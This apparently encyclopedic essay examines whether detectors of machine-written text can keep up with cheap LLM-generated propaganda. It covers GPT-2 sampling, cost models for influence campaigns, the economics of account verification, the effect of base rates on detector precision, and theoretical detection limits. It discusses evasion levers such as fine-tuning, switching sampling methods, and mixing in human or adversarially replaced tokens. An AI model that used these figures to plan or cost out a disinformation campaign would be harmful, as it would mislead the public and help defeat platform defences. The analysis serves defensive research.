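# GPT-2 as a propaganda generator: whether detection can keep up when writing fakes is cheaper than catching them

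## GPT-2 and the claim that fakes would outrun detection

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes by predicting one word after another. The AI laboratory OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but, unusually for the field, withheld the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), explained that OpenAI feared people could use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

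Other writers soon went further, fearing that a machine would produce propaganda for a fraction of a human writer's wage and that programs for detecting machine writing would not adapt fast enough to stop it. If they are right, this changes the economics of influence operations, which are covert, organised efforts to sway a public's opinions or behaviour. Much of the argument depends on how GPT-2 produces its text.

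### How GPT-2 writes

GPT-2 works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary holds 50,257 of them. The model reads up to 1,024 tokens of preceding text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a whole passage as the product of these steps:

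p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here each s is a token, and the bar means "given what came before". Anyone with a copy of the model can also use this formula to calculate how probable a finished passage is under the model, and some detectors do this.

Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on slightly more than eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, taken from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and that had earned at least three points of approval. The model's only task was to predict the next token, so training rewarded plausible continuations whether or not they were true.

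OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Older texts call the two smallest "117M" and "345M", counts that OpenAI later said were wrong. Even the largest model was erratic, and OpenAI reported that it took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. It repeated itself, changed topic abruptly, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

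A user can steer the model by writing the opening of the text. Fine-tuning gives closer control. It trains a finished model further on a smaller set of texts so that the model takes on their style or task. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then request reviews by star rating and product category. A propagandist could do the same with partisan posts, and it would cost far less than training a model from scratch.

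### The choice of the next word

The sampling method is the rule that picks each token from the probabilities. Suppose the text so far reads "The mayor opened the new". The table gives invented probabilities for the next word and the chance of each word under three sampling methods.

| Next word | Untruncated | Top-k (k = 2) | Nucleus (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| library | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
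| school | 0.15 | 0 | 0.19 |
| hospital | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| all other tokens together | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Untruncated sampling, also called pure sampling, uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, here two, and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, here 0.8, and rescales them in the same way. The temperature setting adjusts the probabilities before a token is chosen, and a low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely.

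Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared such methods on GPT-2. When they searched for the most probable continuation overall, the model repeated the same phrase in a loop. Untruncated sampling produced incoherent text, which they traced to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often. In the invented example, the tail has a tenth of the probability. If that held at every step, a twenty-word sentence would have about a one in eight chance of avoiding the tail.

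Top-k sampling removes the tail of unlikely words by keeping the same number of candidates, k, at every step. A small k excludes most of the dozens of nouns that might follow "the new", while a large k lets in unsuitable words after "the United", where only a couple fit. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, varies the number of candidates with the context, and that number tends to range from one token to about a thousand.

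These settings affect detection as well as quality. Text from top-k sampling was more probable under the model than human writing, and text from untruncated sampling was less probable. Nucleus sampling could match the human average with a tuned value of p, but text that matches on one average can still be distinguishable. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that sampling methods that cut off the tail leave their own traces, which a strong detector can learn. But the traces differ between methods, and a user can switch methods by editing one line of settings.

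### The staged release

OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter model in February 2019, the 355-million model in May, the 774-million model in August and the full 1.5-billion model in November. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI first withheld the full model and only in May revised its position to a "staged release" of successively larger versions. That month OpenAI also published sample outputs from all four sizes, about 250,000 for each model and setting, so that researchers could study detection. It gave selected partners access to the larger models. Cornell University studied how readers respond to the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing to see how closely its output would follow an ideology.

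In its February announcement, OpenAI grouped GPT-2 with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, and wrote that together these technologies were "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns". It gave no estimate of the reduction, and it called its decision to withhold the model an experiment that might prove wrong. Many specialists already thought the decision was wrong. One day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction among academic language-processing researchers as largely negative. The critics held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

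OpenAI then looked for misuse of GPT-2. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted possible abusers into three tiers: people with few skills and resources, people who can program well enough to build a malicious tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. On public forums they found some talk of misuse but no working attempts, and the people talking showed little technical understanding. The talk had declined by mid-May. This is fair evidence about amateurs but little evidence about state agencies, which the report considers the most likely to misuse GPT-2 and the hardest to observe. The report also mentions that several governments had experimented with language models.

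Withholding the model could only delay others from building their own. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The cost of training has since fallen so far that anyone who wants a generator of GPT-2's quality can have one. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduced, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the original training cost at about $43,000 and reported that he could now train a better-scoring model in three hours for about $73.

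### The 2019 case for alarm

In August 2019 two US Air Force cyber officers described this fear at length in *The Coming Automation of Propaganda* (Adkins and Hibbard, 2019). They wrote that the public imagined "bots" had interfered in the 2016 US election, when people had done most of the work. Staff had to create and manage accounts by hand, write posts and comments, and read for hours to find messages worth boosting. Adkins and Hibbard described this work as slow and costly. They expected AI to do much of it soon, and proposed the term "machine persona" for software that imitates a live user to push a narrative.

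GPT-2 is their main evidence that automating the writing of fakes was close to solved. They call the claim that the model was too dangerous to release "perhaps an exaggeration", but are impressed that an ordinary desktop computer could run it and that test readers found its news stories nearly as credible as real ones. They add that social media ranking systems give extra weight to early reactions, so a small burst of activity around a new post can push it into thousands of feeds.

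In their central scenario, which combines these pieces, someone posts a fabricated video of New York police officers beating a man to death. Machine personas argue with doubters, downvote them, accuse them of a cover-up, and boost any comment that threatens violence. Real users spread the story to millions within hours. An operation on this scale took a state's resources in 2016, but they argue that with AI, a minor state or even a talented individual working alone could run one.

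The article is a forecast, and it contains no prices, wages or output figures. Much of its scenario also has little to do with generated text. The video starts the affair, and the votes that lift it up the page need many accounts but no language model. GPT-2 would supply the replies and accusations that make a false consensus look real. That is a substantial share of the labour the officers describe, but without cost figures we can't tell whether it is the expensive share.

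Adkins and Hibbard expected little help from detection. Generated text still had an "off" quality, but they saw no reason for that to last, because better software could learn to copy any feature that marks content as real. They proposed instead a more sceptical public, new laws, and stricter checks when someone opens an account. They accepted that no such check would stop everyone, and wanted only to make reaching a mass audience "prohibitively expensive".

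### Three families of detector

A detector is a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It does not assess whether the text is true, since both people and machines can write accurate or false statements. Most detectors rely on stylometry, the practice of judging who or what wrote a text from measurable features of its language. Solaiman and colleagues sort the detectors of 2019 into three families, from simplest to most complex.

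Simple classifiers learn from scratch to separate a model's output from human writing. OpenAI's version counted single words and pairs of words, gave more weight to the rarer ones, and combined the counts into one score. Such a program is small and needs little computing power. It uses no information about grammar or meaning beyond those counts, and it needs labelled examples of both human and model text for training.

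Zero-shot detection needs no examples from the generator. The defender takes an existing language model, such as GPT-2 itself, and calculates the suspect text's probability with the formula given earlier. Top-k sampling picks only from the model's most likely words, so its output is usually more probable than human writing of the same length, and the detector flags text that scores above a threshold. The method's weakness is that the score changes when the generator uses a different sampling method. Fine-tuning the generator also changes the score, because the text then comes from a model whose probabilities the defender does not have.

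A fine-tuned classifier is an existing language model trained further on texts labelled as human or machine-written. Zellers and colleagues did this with Grover, a GPT-2-style model they had built to write and detect fake news. OpenAI used RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than write it. These detectors can pick up patterns that word counts miss, but they require more computing and still need labelled examples.

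A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as machine-written. The base rate is the share of all texts examined that are machine-written, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are. When the base rate is low, even a small false positive rate can lower precision so much that most of the posts flagged for a moderator are human work. For this reason, OpenAI thought that a detector in real use would probably need to be between 99.9 and 99.99 percent accurate on many kinds of generated text.

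### The argument in four premises

The claim that fakes will outrun detection, and that propagandists will profit from it, needs four premises:

1. Machine-written text is much cheaper than human-written text.
2. It persuades readers well enough to be of use.
3. Detectors adapt more slowly than generators change, or at greater cost.
4. Defence against influence operations depends on detecting the text.

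Any of them can be false while the others are true, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Well after GPT-2's release, it was still unclear whether generating text by machine cost less than paying people to write it. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a record of expert discussion, reports that some participants thought human labour might still be more cost-effective, while others thought automation was far cheaper than training and paying people. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) argues that automation is cheaper, and predicts that lower costs will draw in more actors and make personalised messages affordable. Any estimate should include the cost of human review. If half of GPT-2's drafts are usable, someone must read two on average to get one, and Solaiman and colleagues found it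 hard to get consistently convincing messages without considerable human oversight. Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) addresses this comparison between machine and human authorship.

Testing whether text persuades people requires experiments with readers. Early studies mostly measured whether people found machine-written articles credible or trustworthy, which is a weaker test than whether the articles changed anyone's opinion. A propagandist who now pays people to write mediocre posts only needs a machine whose posts work about as well.

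Studying the race between generators and detectors takes both mathematics, which can show whether detection has a ceiling, and laboratory tests. The informative tests change the generator after the detector's training has ended, through a new sampling method, fine-tuning or a larger model, because a high score against one fixed generator does not show whether detection can keep up. Zellers and colleagues describe the contest as a game between an adversary and a verifier, and expect an escalating "arms race". Their verifier has unlimited real news but few fakes from any one adversary, since a platform gets its examples from accounts it has already caught, and this shortage favours the attacker. But they also found that their generator, Grover, was the best detector of its own output, and they concluded that releasing strong generators would help the defence.

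The claim assumes that detection depends on text, a premise OpenAI itself rejected in 2019. Platforms also examine metadata, which is information about a message other than its words. Solaiman and colleagues list the time a user took to write a text, the number of accounts at one network address, and the pattern of links among users. These signals work the same whether a person or a machine wrote the post. Solaiman and colleagues concede that, in the limit, generated text would match human text and content analysis would fail, but they doubt that better text alone would be enough to enable major misuse. Generating text easily does not give a propagandist a thousand accounts with plausible histories. The evidence on this point comes from investigations of real operations, which can show whether the wording of the posts or the behaviour of the accounts gave them away.

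## What it costs to write propaganda by machine and what it costs to catch it

In October 2020, experts met to discuss GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2 with more than a hundred times as many parameters. They disagreed about whether human labour would stay cheaper than automation, but according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, they agreed that someone should study the costs. Micah Musser of Georgetown University did so in 2023.

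### Musser's cost model

Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* compares having a person write a short social media post with having a model draft it and a person approve the draft.

A human-written post costs w / L, where w is the writer's hourly wage and L is the number of posts they write in an hour. Musser took both numbers from press reports on Russian operations, mainly the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg. Pay ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, based on job advertisements, a leaked budget and an offer made to a reporter, and staff wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post therefore costs between 6 cents and $1.91, and 44 cents on average.

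The machine-assisted post needs three more quantities. The first, α, is how many times faster a person can obtain and review a draft than write a post. IC is the price of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable, if necessary after a light edit. The model saves money when

(w / (αL) + IC) / p < w / L

The term in brackets is the cost of one draft, made up of the reviewer's time and the computing. Dividing it by p gives the cost per usable draft, including the cost of the rejected ones. Musser estimated the computing cost, IC, at 0.06 to 2.4 cents for a 40-token post. No one had measured α for propagandists, so Musser used a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers who use AI to complete their code.

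Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations of these values. On average, the model became worthwhile once 25 percent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 percent range of 12 to 51 percent. If 75 percent were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million of roughly $4.4 million in writing costs. That estimate is very loose, ranging from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Ten million posts is a realistic size for a state propaganda campaign. Musser estimated 17 million posts each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia and 5 million for Russia, from data that Twitter released on accounts it had removed. Some of these totals overstate how much a language model could save in wages, because many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were automated quotations from the Quran, which nobody was paid to write.

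Without human review, a propagandist saves about 43 cents a post and would recover the $600 cost of fine-tuning an openly available model after about 1,400 posts. In 2023 Musser thought skipping review was unrealistic for most campaigns, except those that only aim to distract people and can tolerate bad posts. Training a model from scratch made little sense even for a state. If training cost $4.6 million, an estimate for GPT-3, a perfectly reliable private model would be cheaper overall than the $600 one only in campaigns of more than about 410 million posts.

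### Monitoring access to commercial models

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for propagandists and close their accounts. Musser treats each closure as a fine of half an hour to two hours of wages, because a worker might need that long to get access again. If 75 percent of drafts are usable and the only alternative is to pay human writers, the company would have to catch the propagandist about once in every 25 drafts to make the model not worth using. If it catches the propagandist less than once in a thousand drafts, monitoring makes almost no difference to the propagandist's costs.

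Open models, which anyone can download and run privately, remove most of this deterrent. A propagandist who keeps losing accounts can switch to an open model instead of going back to human writers. Monitoring can therefore raise the propagandist's costs by at most the difference in cost between using the monitored model and using the open one.

Musser gives two inconsistent figures for that maximum over ten million posts. One is under $250,000, for an open model 90 percent as reliable as the commercial one. The other is $740,000, for an open model with 70 percent usable drafts against the commercial model's 75 percent. The models are closer in reliability in the second case, so the cost should be lower. Putting Musser's average inputs into the published formula gives about $96,000, so the figure under $250,000 looks more trustworthy.

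Open models have since come closer to the leading ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. Short political posts probably don't need the latest model. If the open model's drafts are just as usable, monitoring has no deterrent value under the formula.

### When GPT-2 was worth using

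Goldstein, Sastry, Musser and colleagues give a simpler rule in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They leave out the price of running the model, which is small beside wages. A model then pays when

reviewing speed / writing speed > 1 / p

The right-hand side is the average number of drafts someone must read to find a usable one. If one draft in five is usable, using the model saves labor if a person can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one.

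To apply the rule to GPT-2, suppose a worker earns $5 an hour and can write 10 posts or review 60 in that time. Reviewing is six times as fast, so GPT-2 saves money if the worker needs fewer than six drafts for each usable post. OpenAI reported reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics. Solaiman and colleagues write that the Cornell researchers who tested readers' reactions to GPT-2's news stories kept the most readable 3 or 4 of every 20.

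| How the post is produced | Drafts read per usable post | Usable posts per hour | Labour cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | none | 10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-2, half the drafts usable | 2 | 30 | $0.17 |
| GPT-2, 4 of 20 usable | 5 | 12 | $0.42 |
| GPT-2, 3 of 20 usable | 6.7 | 9 | $0.56 |

On familiar topics, GPT-2 would have cut labour costs by two-thirds. At the Cornell selection rate, it would have roughly broken even, saving a little if four of 20 drafts were usable and losing a little if three were. According to another note in the same report, the best 2 or 3 of 25 drafts were selected. At that rate, a worker would find only 5 to 7 usable posts an hour, and writing them by hand would be cheaper.

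Neither source measured what a propagandist would accept. A "reasonable" sample about Brexit might still argue for the wrong side, so half is probably too high an estimate of the share a propagandist could use. But the Cornell researchers wanted a few good stories for an experiment, and a less demanding user might have kept more. They were also selecting news stories, which take longer to check than short posts but also longer to write. GPT-2 was probably worth using for loose commentary on well-known subjects, and probably not for technical subjects or for articles that had to hold up under careful reading.

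Editing weak drafts instead of discarding them raises the usable share but slows the reviewing, so a propagandist who edits every weak draft may save no more than one who discards many of them.

### How far the price of text has fallen

GPT-2 had no price per word, because users ran it on their own computers. GPT-3 launched in June 2020 at $60 per million tokens, according to Metronome's *OpenAI API*. When Musser collected prices in 2023, OpenAI charged the same for text generated by GPT-4, a far more capable model.

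Prices then fell steeply. LLM Reference's *OpenAI API Models*, a catalogue updated in November 2026, lists GPT-5 Nano, a small model from 2025, at 40 cents. In an April 2026 comparison, Willison found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash was the cheapest small model, at 28 cents. DeepSeek's own site gives the same price. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI was cutting the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by roughly 80 percent under pressure from cheap Chinese models.

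The table gives the cost of generating ten million posts of 40 tokens each. It excludes the cost of the user's prompts.

| Model | Date of price | Price per million tokens written | Ten million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | $60 | $24,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $60 | $24,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | $0.28 | $112 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | $1.20 | $480 |
| GPT-5 Nano | November 2026 | $0.40 | $160 |
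| GPT-6 Luna | November 2026 | $0.50 | $200 |

Comparing the prices of different models understates the fall in cost, because newer models also write better. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, but none of the benchmarks behind these figures measures propaganda.

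For a propagandist, though, better models have saved more money than cheaper ones. Even in 2020, the computing for ten million posts cost $24,000, when human authors would have cost about $4.4 million. Paying people to review the drafts cost more than the computing. At 60 drafts an hour, checking ten million posts takes about 167,000 hours, or more than $830,000 at $5 an hour, even if every draft is usable. The propagandist avoids that expense only by trusting the model enough to post its drafts unread.

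*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes that fully automated production of influence content is already within reach, using small models that run on the operator's own hardware. In its tests, the invented personas kept a consistent style across contexts. That consistency would help a long campaign, but it might also help a detector recognise the personas. These results are evidence about the text, and a working campaign needs much more than text.

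Machines can now write propaganda more cheaply than people can, so those who expected human labour to stay cheaper were wrong. Even the cheapest human post in Musser's range, at 6 cents, costs more than a thousand times as much as an unreviewed post from GPT-5.6 Luna. But propagandists don't always choose the cheapest method. Musser notes that deepfakes, or fabricated videos, stayed a minor part of Russian operations long after the technology existed, although analysts had predicted a wave of them. An agency that rewards its departments for the size of their staff has little reason to automate their work. Other propagandists may wait until the tools are easy to use.

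### What limits an operation now

Posting requires an account, and platforms usually make new users confirm a phone number by text message. A grey market sells these confirmations in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) presents an index of the prices, which the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* also describes. In the year to July 2025, a confirmation cost about 10 cents on average for X or Instagram, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

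Those prices are low, but they exceed the price of the text. Suppose each account on X publishes 100 posts before the platform removes it. Ten million posts would then require 100,000 accounts, and the confirmations alone would cost $10,000, about twenty times the cost of generating the text with GPT-5.6 Luna. Some purchases also fail. When the University of Cambridge researchers tried to confirm fake US Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked 21 percent of the time, while another's worked more than 90 percent.

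The operator must then find an audience for each confirmed account and hide its links to the others. Musser writes that maintaining a large set of accounts often costs more than producing content, and that the difficulty of keeping them undetected limits how far a campaign can grow.

A 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge found that 200 fake comments cost about ten euros, or 5 cents each. A language model can now write the text of a comment for a few thousandths of a cent, but a seller still has to provide the accounts and publish the comments.

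How much a propagandist saves by using machine-written text depends on the share of the budget that used to go to writers. If it was a fifth, generating text for free cuts the total by at most a fifth. Too little is public about how propaganda organisations spend their money to say what the share is. An operator may also keep spending the same amount and have the former writers build accounts and find audiences instead.

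### Computing and retraining

A platform that wants to catch generated posts has to pay for computing to score each text, retraining the detector as generators change, and people to check what the detector flags. The platform also harms the users it wrongly accuses.

The computing needed for detection is cheap. A detector can process a whole text at once instead of token by token. Solaiman and colleagues identified text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 using detectors with only 125 million and 356 million parameters. Companies also charge less for reading text than for writing it. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* gives Luna's price as 20 cents per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, a ratio of one to six. For DeepSeek V4 Flash the ratio is one to two.

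A platform must score every post because it doesn't know which ones are fake. Scoring only the fakes would cost less than writing them. If 1 percent of ten million 40-token posts are synthetic, then at Luna's prices the propagandist pays $4.80 to write the 100,000 fakes, and the platform pays $80 to score all ten million posts. The platform pays about 17 times as much, but $80 is trivial for a platform with ten million posts, and a purpose-built detector could cost even less.

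Retraining a detector takes more effort than money. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on text from small models does worse on text from a larger one, so a platform needs fresh examples whenever generators change. At DeepSeek's price, generating 250,000 texts of 500 tokens each costs about $35. Engineers must then retrain the detector and check that it hasn't begun to flag more human writers.

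Text from a privately fine-tuned generator is harder to detect, because the platform can't download the generator to produce training examples for its detector. The propagandist benefits from the delay before the detector is retrained, even if retraining costs little.

### The effect of the base rate

The expensive part of detection begins after the detector flags a post. Suppose it correctly classifies 95 percent of synthetic posts and 95 percent of human ones, close to the accuracy OpenAI reported for its best GPT-2 detector. Of the same ten million posts, 100,000 are synthetic and 9.9 million are human. The detector catches 95,000 of the synthetic posts but also flags 495,000 human ones, so only about 16 percent of the 590,000 flagged posts are synthetic.

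The next table varies the accuracy and the base rate for the same ten million posts.

| Share synthetic | Accuracy on each class | Synthetic posts caught | Human posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 95,000 | 495,000 | 16% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99,900 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 30% | 95% | 2,850,000 | 350,000 | 89% |

In a laboratory test where half the texts are synthetic, the same 95 percent detector has a precision of 95 percent. On a platform where synthetic posts are rare, a detector would need something like the 99.9 percent accuracy that OpenAI thought necessary for real use. Rechecking the flagged posts with a second, equally accurate detector would raise precision to about 78 percent if the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated. But detectors that rely on similar features of language tend to misjudge the same people.

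Precision also improves as machine writing becomes more common, but many people use language models to correct or translate their posts. If 30 percent of posts are synthetic, most flagged posts are machine-written, but a flag is very weak evidence that the person posting is a propagandist.

### Reviewers and wrongly accused users

Checking the 590,000 flagged posts at 60 an hour would take about 9,800 hours. At an assumed $15 an hour, that is roughly $147,000, compared with the $4.80 the propagandist paid for the text. Review also cost more than writing before language models, but the gap was much smaller. At Musser's average, human authors would have charged about $44,000 for 100,000 posts.

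Checking whether a post is true is a different and often larger task. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the cost of generating a false article with the cost of having an AI agent check its facts. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cent, while checking it cost over 20 cents, more than a hundred times as much. Web searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up about two-thirds of the checking cost on average. With more expensive generators, checking cost only several times as much as writing. A fact-checker can reuse one finding for every post that repeats the claim, so the ratio for a whole campaign should be lower.

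Skilled human checking is even more expensive. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) considers an attacker who floods a scientific conference with generated papers. It cites a cost of $2.33 for a model to produce one paper, while reviewing the flood would take unpaid experts thousands of hours. The attack is hypothetical, and a conference must review every submission, while a social network need not review every post. But in both cases the imbalance arises because people have to read what a machine wrote.

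A platform could save the $147,000 by deleting every flagged post automatically, but it would then remove about five human posts for each synthetic one. Users would bear most of the harm, through lost posts, suspended accounts and time spent on appeals, and there is no agreed dollar value for it. The platform can raise the detector's threshold to flag fewer human posts, but the detector will then miss more fakes.

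Judging whole accounts reduces both problems. If its errors were random, the detector in the example would flag about 95 of 100 synthetic posts from one account and about 5 of 100 posts from an ordinary user. The reviewer can examine the account once, and closing it forces the propagandist to build another. But the detector's errors aren't random. Someone whose natural style resembles machine text may be flagged repeatedly, so reviewers still need evidence from the account's behaviour before they close it.

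## How far detection is possible in principle

Retraining a detector helps only while machine text still differs from human text. Solaiman and colleagues conceded in 2019 that a perfect generator would leave no difference to find. No existing model is perfect, so researchers have tried to work out how well a detector can do when the difference is small.

### Total variation distance

Human writing and machine writing can each be modeled as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible text. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two distributions differ. It is half the sum, over all texts, of the absolute difference between each text's two probabilities. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

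TV also limits what a detector can do, because it is the largest possible gap between the share of machine texts a detector flags and the share of human texts it flags. If TV is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts can catch at most 11 percent of machine texts. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that when half of all texts are machine-written, even the best detector is wrong (1 − TV)/2 of the time. At a TV of 0.1 that is 45 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

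### The limit for a single text

Raising a detector's threshold flags fewer human texts by mistake but misses more fakes. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged (the false positive rate) at every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

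Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that no detector can exceed

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

As described above, the share of machine texts caught can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV at any threshold. The formula gives the area under the highest curve that stays within this limit. For a TV of 0.1, the area is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595.

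| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The limit holds for any two sources of text, so its value depends on which human writers the model is compared with. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the human text could come from one person or one group, and that an adversary could train a model to imitate that group. A model fine-tuned on posts by one party's supporters might produce text very similar to their posts but not to a newspaper's articles.

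Their pessimism about the future also depends on better models having a lower TV. They could not measure TV directly because there are far too many possible texts, so they sorted GPT-2's tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared GPT-2's output with human web text. The estimated TV fell as the model grew. But sorting 50,257 tokens into five groups hides most of the differences a detector could use, so the experiment shows a trend within one family of models and reveals little about the actual TV.

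### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a platform investigating an account often has hundreds of texts to examine. Small differences between machine and human writing add up across those texts, just as a thousand tosses would expose a coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time, though one toss would not.

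The proof uses the set of texts that best separates the two sources. If TV is 0.1, a machine produces texts from this set 10 percentage points more often than people do. The detector counts how many of an account's n texts belong to the set, and labels the account a machine if the count is closer to what it would expect from a machine than from a person. If the texts are independent, each kind of error has a probability of at most e^(−n × TV²/2). For a TV of 0.1, this bound is 22 percent with 300 texts and 0.7 percent with 1,000.

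From this they derive the number of texts that is enough for a chosen AUROC, here called A:

n ≥ (1/TV²) × ln(2/(1 − A))

With a TV of 0.1, reaching an AUROC of 0.90 takes 100 × ln(20), or about 300, texts, and reaching 0.99 takes about 530. Halving the TV quadruples both numbers. The proof assumes that the best detector exactly reaches the limit of Sadasivan and colleagues, which isn't always true. The best detector's AUROC is always at least (1 + TV)/2, and using that minimum instead raises the numbers to about 460 and 920. They still grow in proportion to 1/TV², so the argument still holds.

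Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on human text and GPT-2 text. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent text should have raised the AUROC to only about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

Length has a similar effect within a single text. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) had already studied this for models such as GPT-2 in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*. At a fixed false positive rate, the best detector's chance of missing a machine text shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where n is the number of tokens and D measures how much worse the model predicts human text than a perfect model would. If D were 0.01, the detector would miss about a third of 100-token texts and almost no 1,000-token texts. A better model has a smaller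 D, so a detector needs longer texts to recognise its output. This helps propagandists who write short posts, unless the platform tests the posts together.

Schnell observes that the two results from 2023 are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe how much a detector can learn from one observation at a given total variation distance (TV), while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how evidence accumulates when some difference remains. Extra text can't make the best detector worse, but it brings the errors towards zero only if it keeps adding new evidence.

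### Dependent posts and mixed accounts

Real posts are rarely independent. An account that publishes the same slogan 300 times gives little more evidence than one that publishes it once. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to posts that depend on earlier ones, measuring the strength of that dependence as ρ, a number between 0 and 1. They conclude that detection remains possible at any TV above zero, but their proof works only while the average dependence per post stays below half the TV. If TV is 0.1 and posts come in groups of ten on one topic, ρ has to stay below about 0.056. Detection may still be possible when dependence is stronger, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

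Accounts can also mix human and machine writing. According to *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), if a share α of a text's sentences is indistinguishable from human writing, the number of sentences a detector needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α)². The same arithmetic applies to posts. If a person writes half of an account's posts, the detector needs four times as many, or 1,200 instead of 300, and if a person writes nine-tenths, it needs a hundred times as many.

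That calculation assumes that the text mixed with the model's output is ordinary human writing. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) studies the worst case, where an adversary may replace a share of the tokens in whatever way hides the model best. The exact share that makes detection impossible depends on the largest factor by which the model overuses any token in any context, compared with the human writer it most resembles. If the factor is 1.25, ideal replacements for 1 − 1/1.25, or 20 percent, of the tokens make the output indistinguishable from that person's writing, however long the text is. With fewer replacements, detection errors still shrink towards zero as the text grows.

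This result qualifies the claim by Chakraborty and colleagues that detection is always possible with enough text, though probably only mildly for real propaganda. The factor comes from the single most revealing token, so it is likely to be large, and a factor of 10 would move the boundary to 90 percent. The adversary would also need to know the human writer's exact probabilities. The proof simplifies writing by treating it as a process with a fixed, limited memory.

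### Judging an account by its flags

A weak detector can be enough to judge an account. Suppose it flags 2 percent of machine posts and 0.1 percent of human posts. It is nearly useless for single posts because it misses 98 percent of the fakes. But over 500 posts, a machine account gets 10 flags on average, compared with 0.5 for a human account. The table shows the results at different thresholds, assuming the posts are independent.

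| Flags needed to label an account a machine | Machine accounts caught | Human accounts wrongly flagged, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 394,000 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 14,300 |
| 5 | 97% | 170 |
| 8 | 78% | fewer than 1 |

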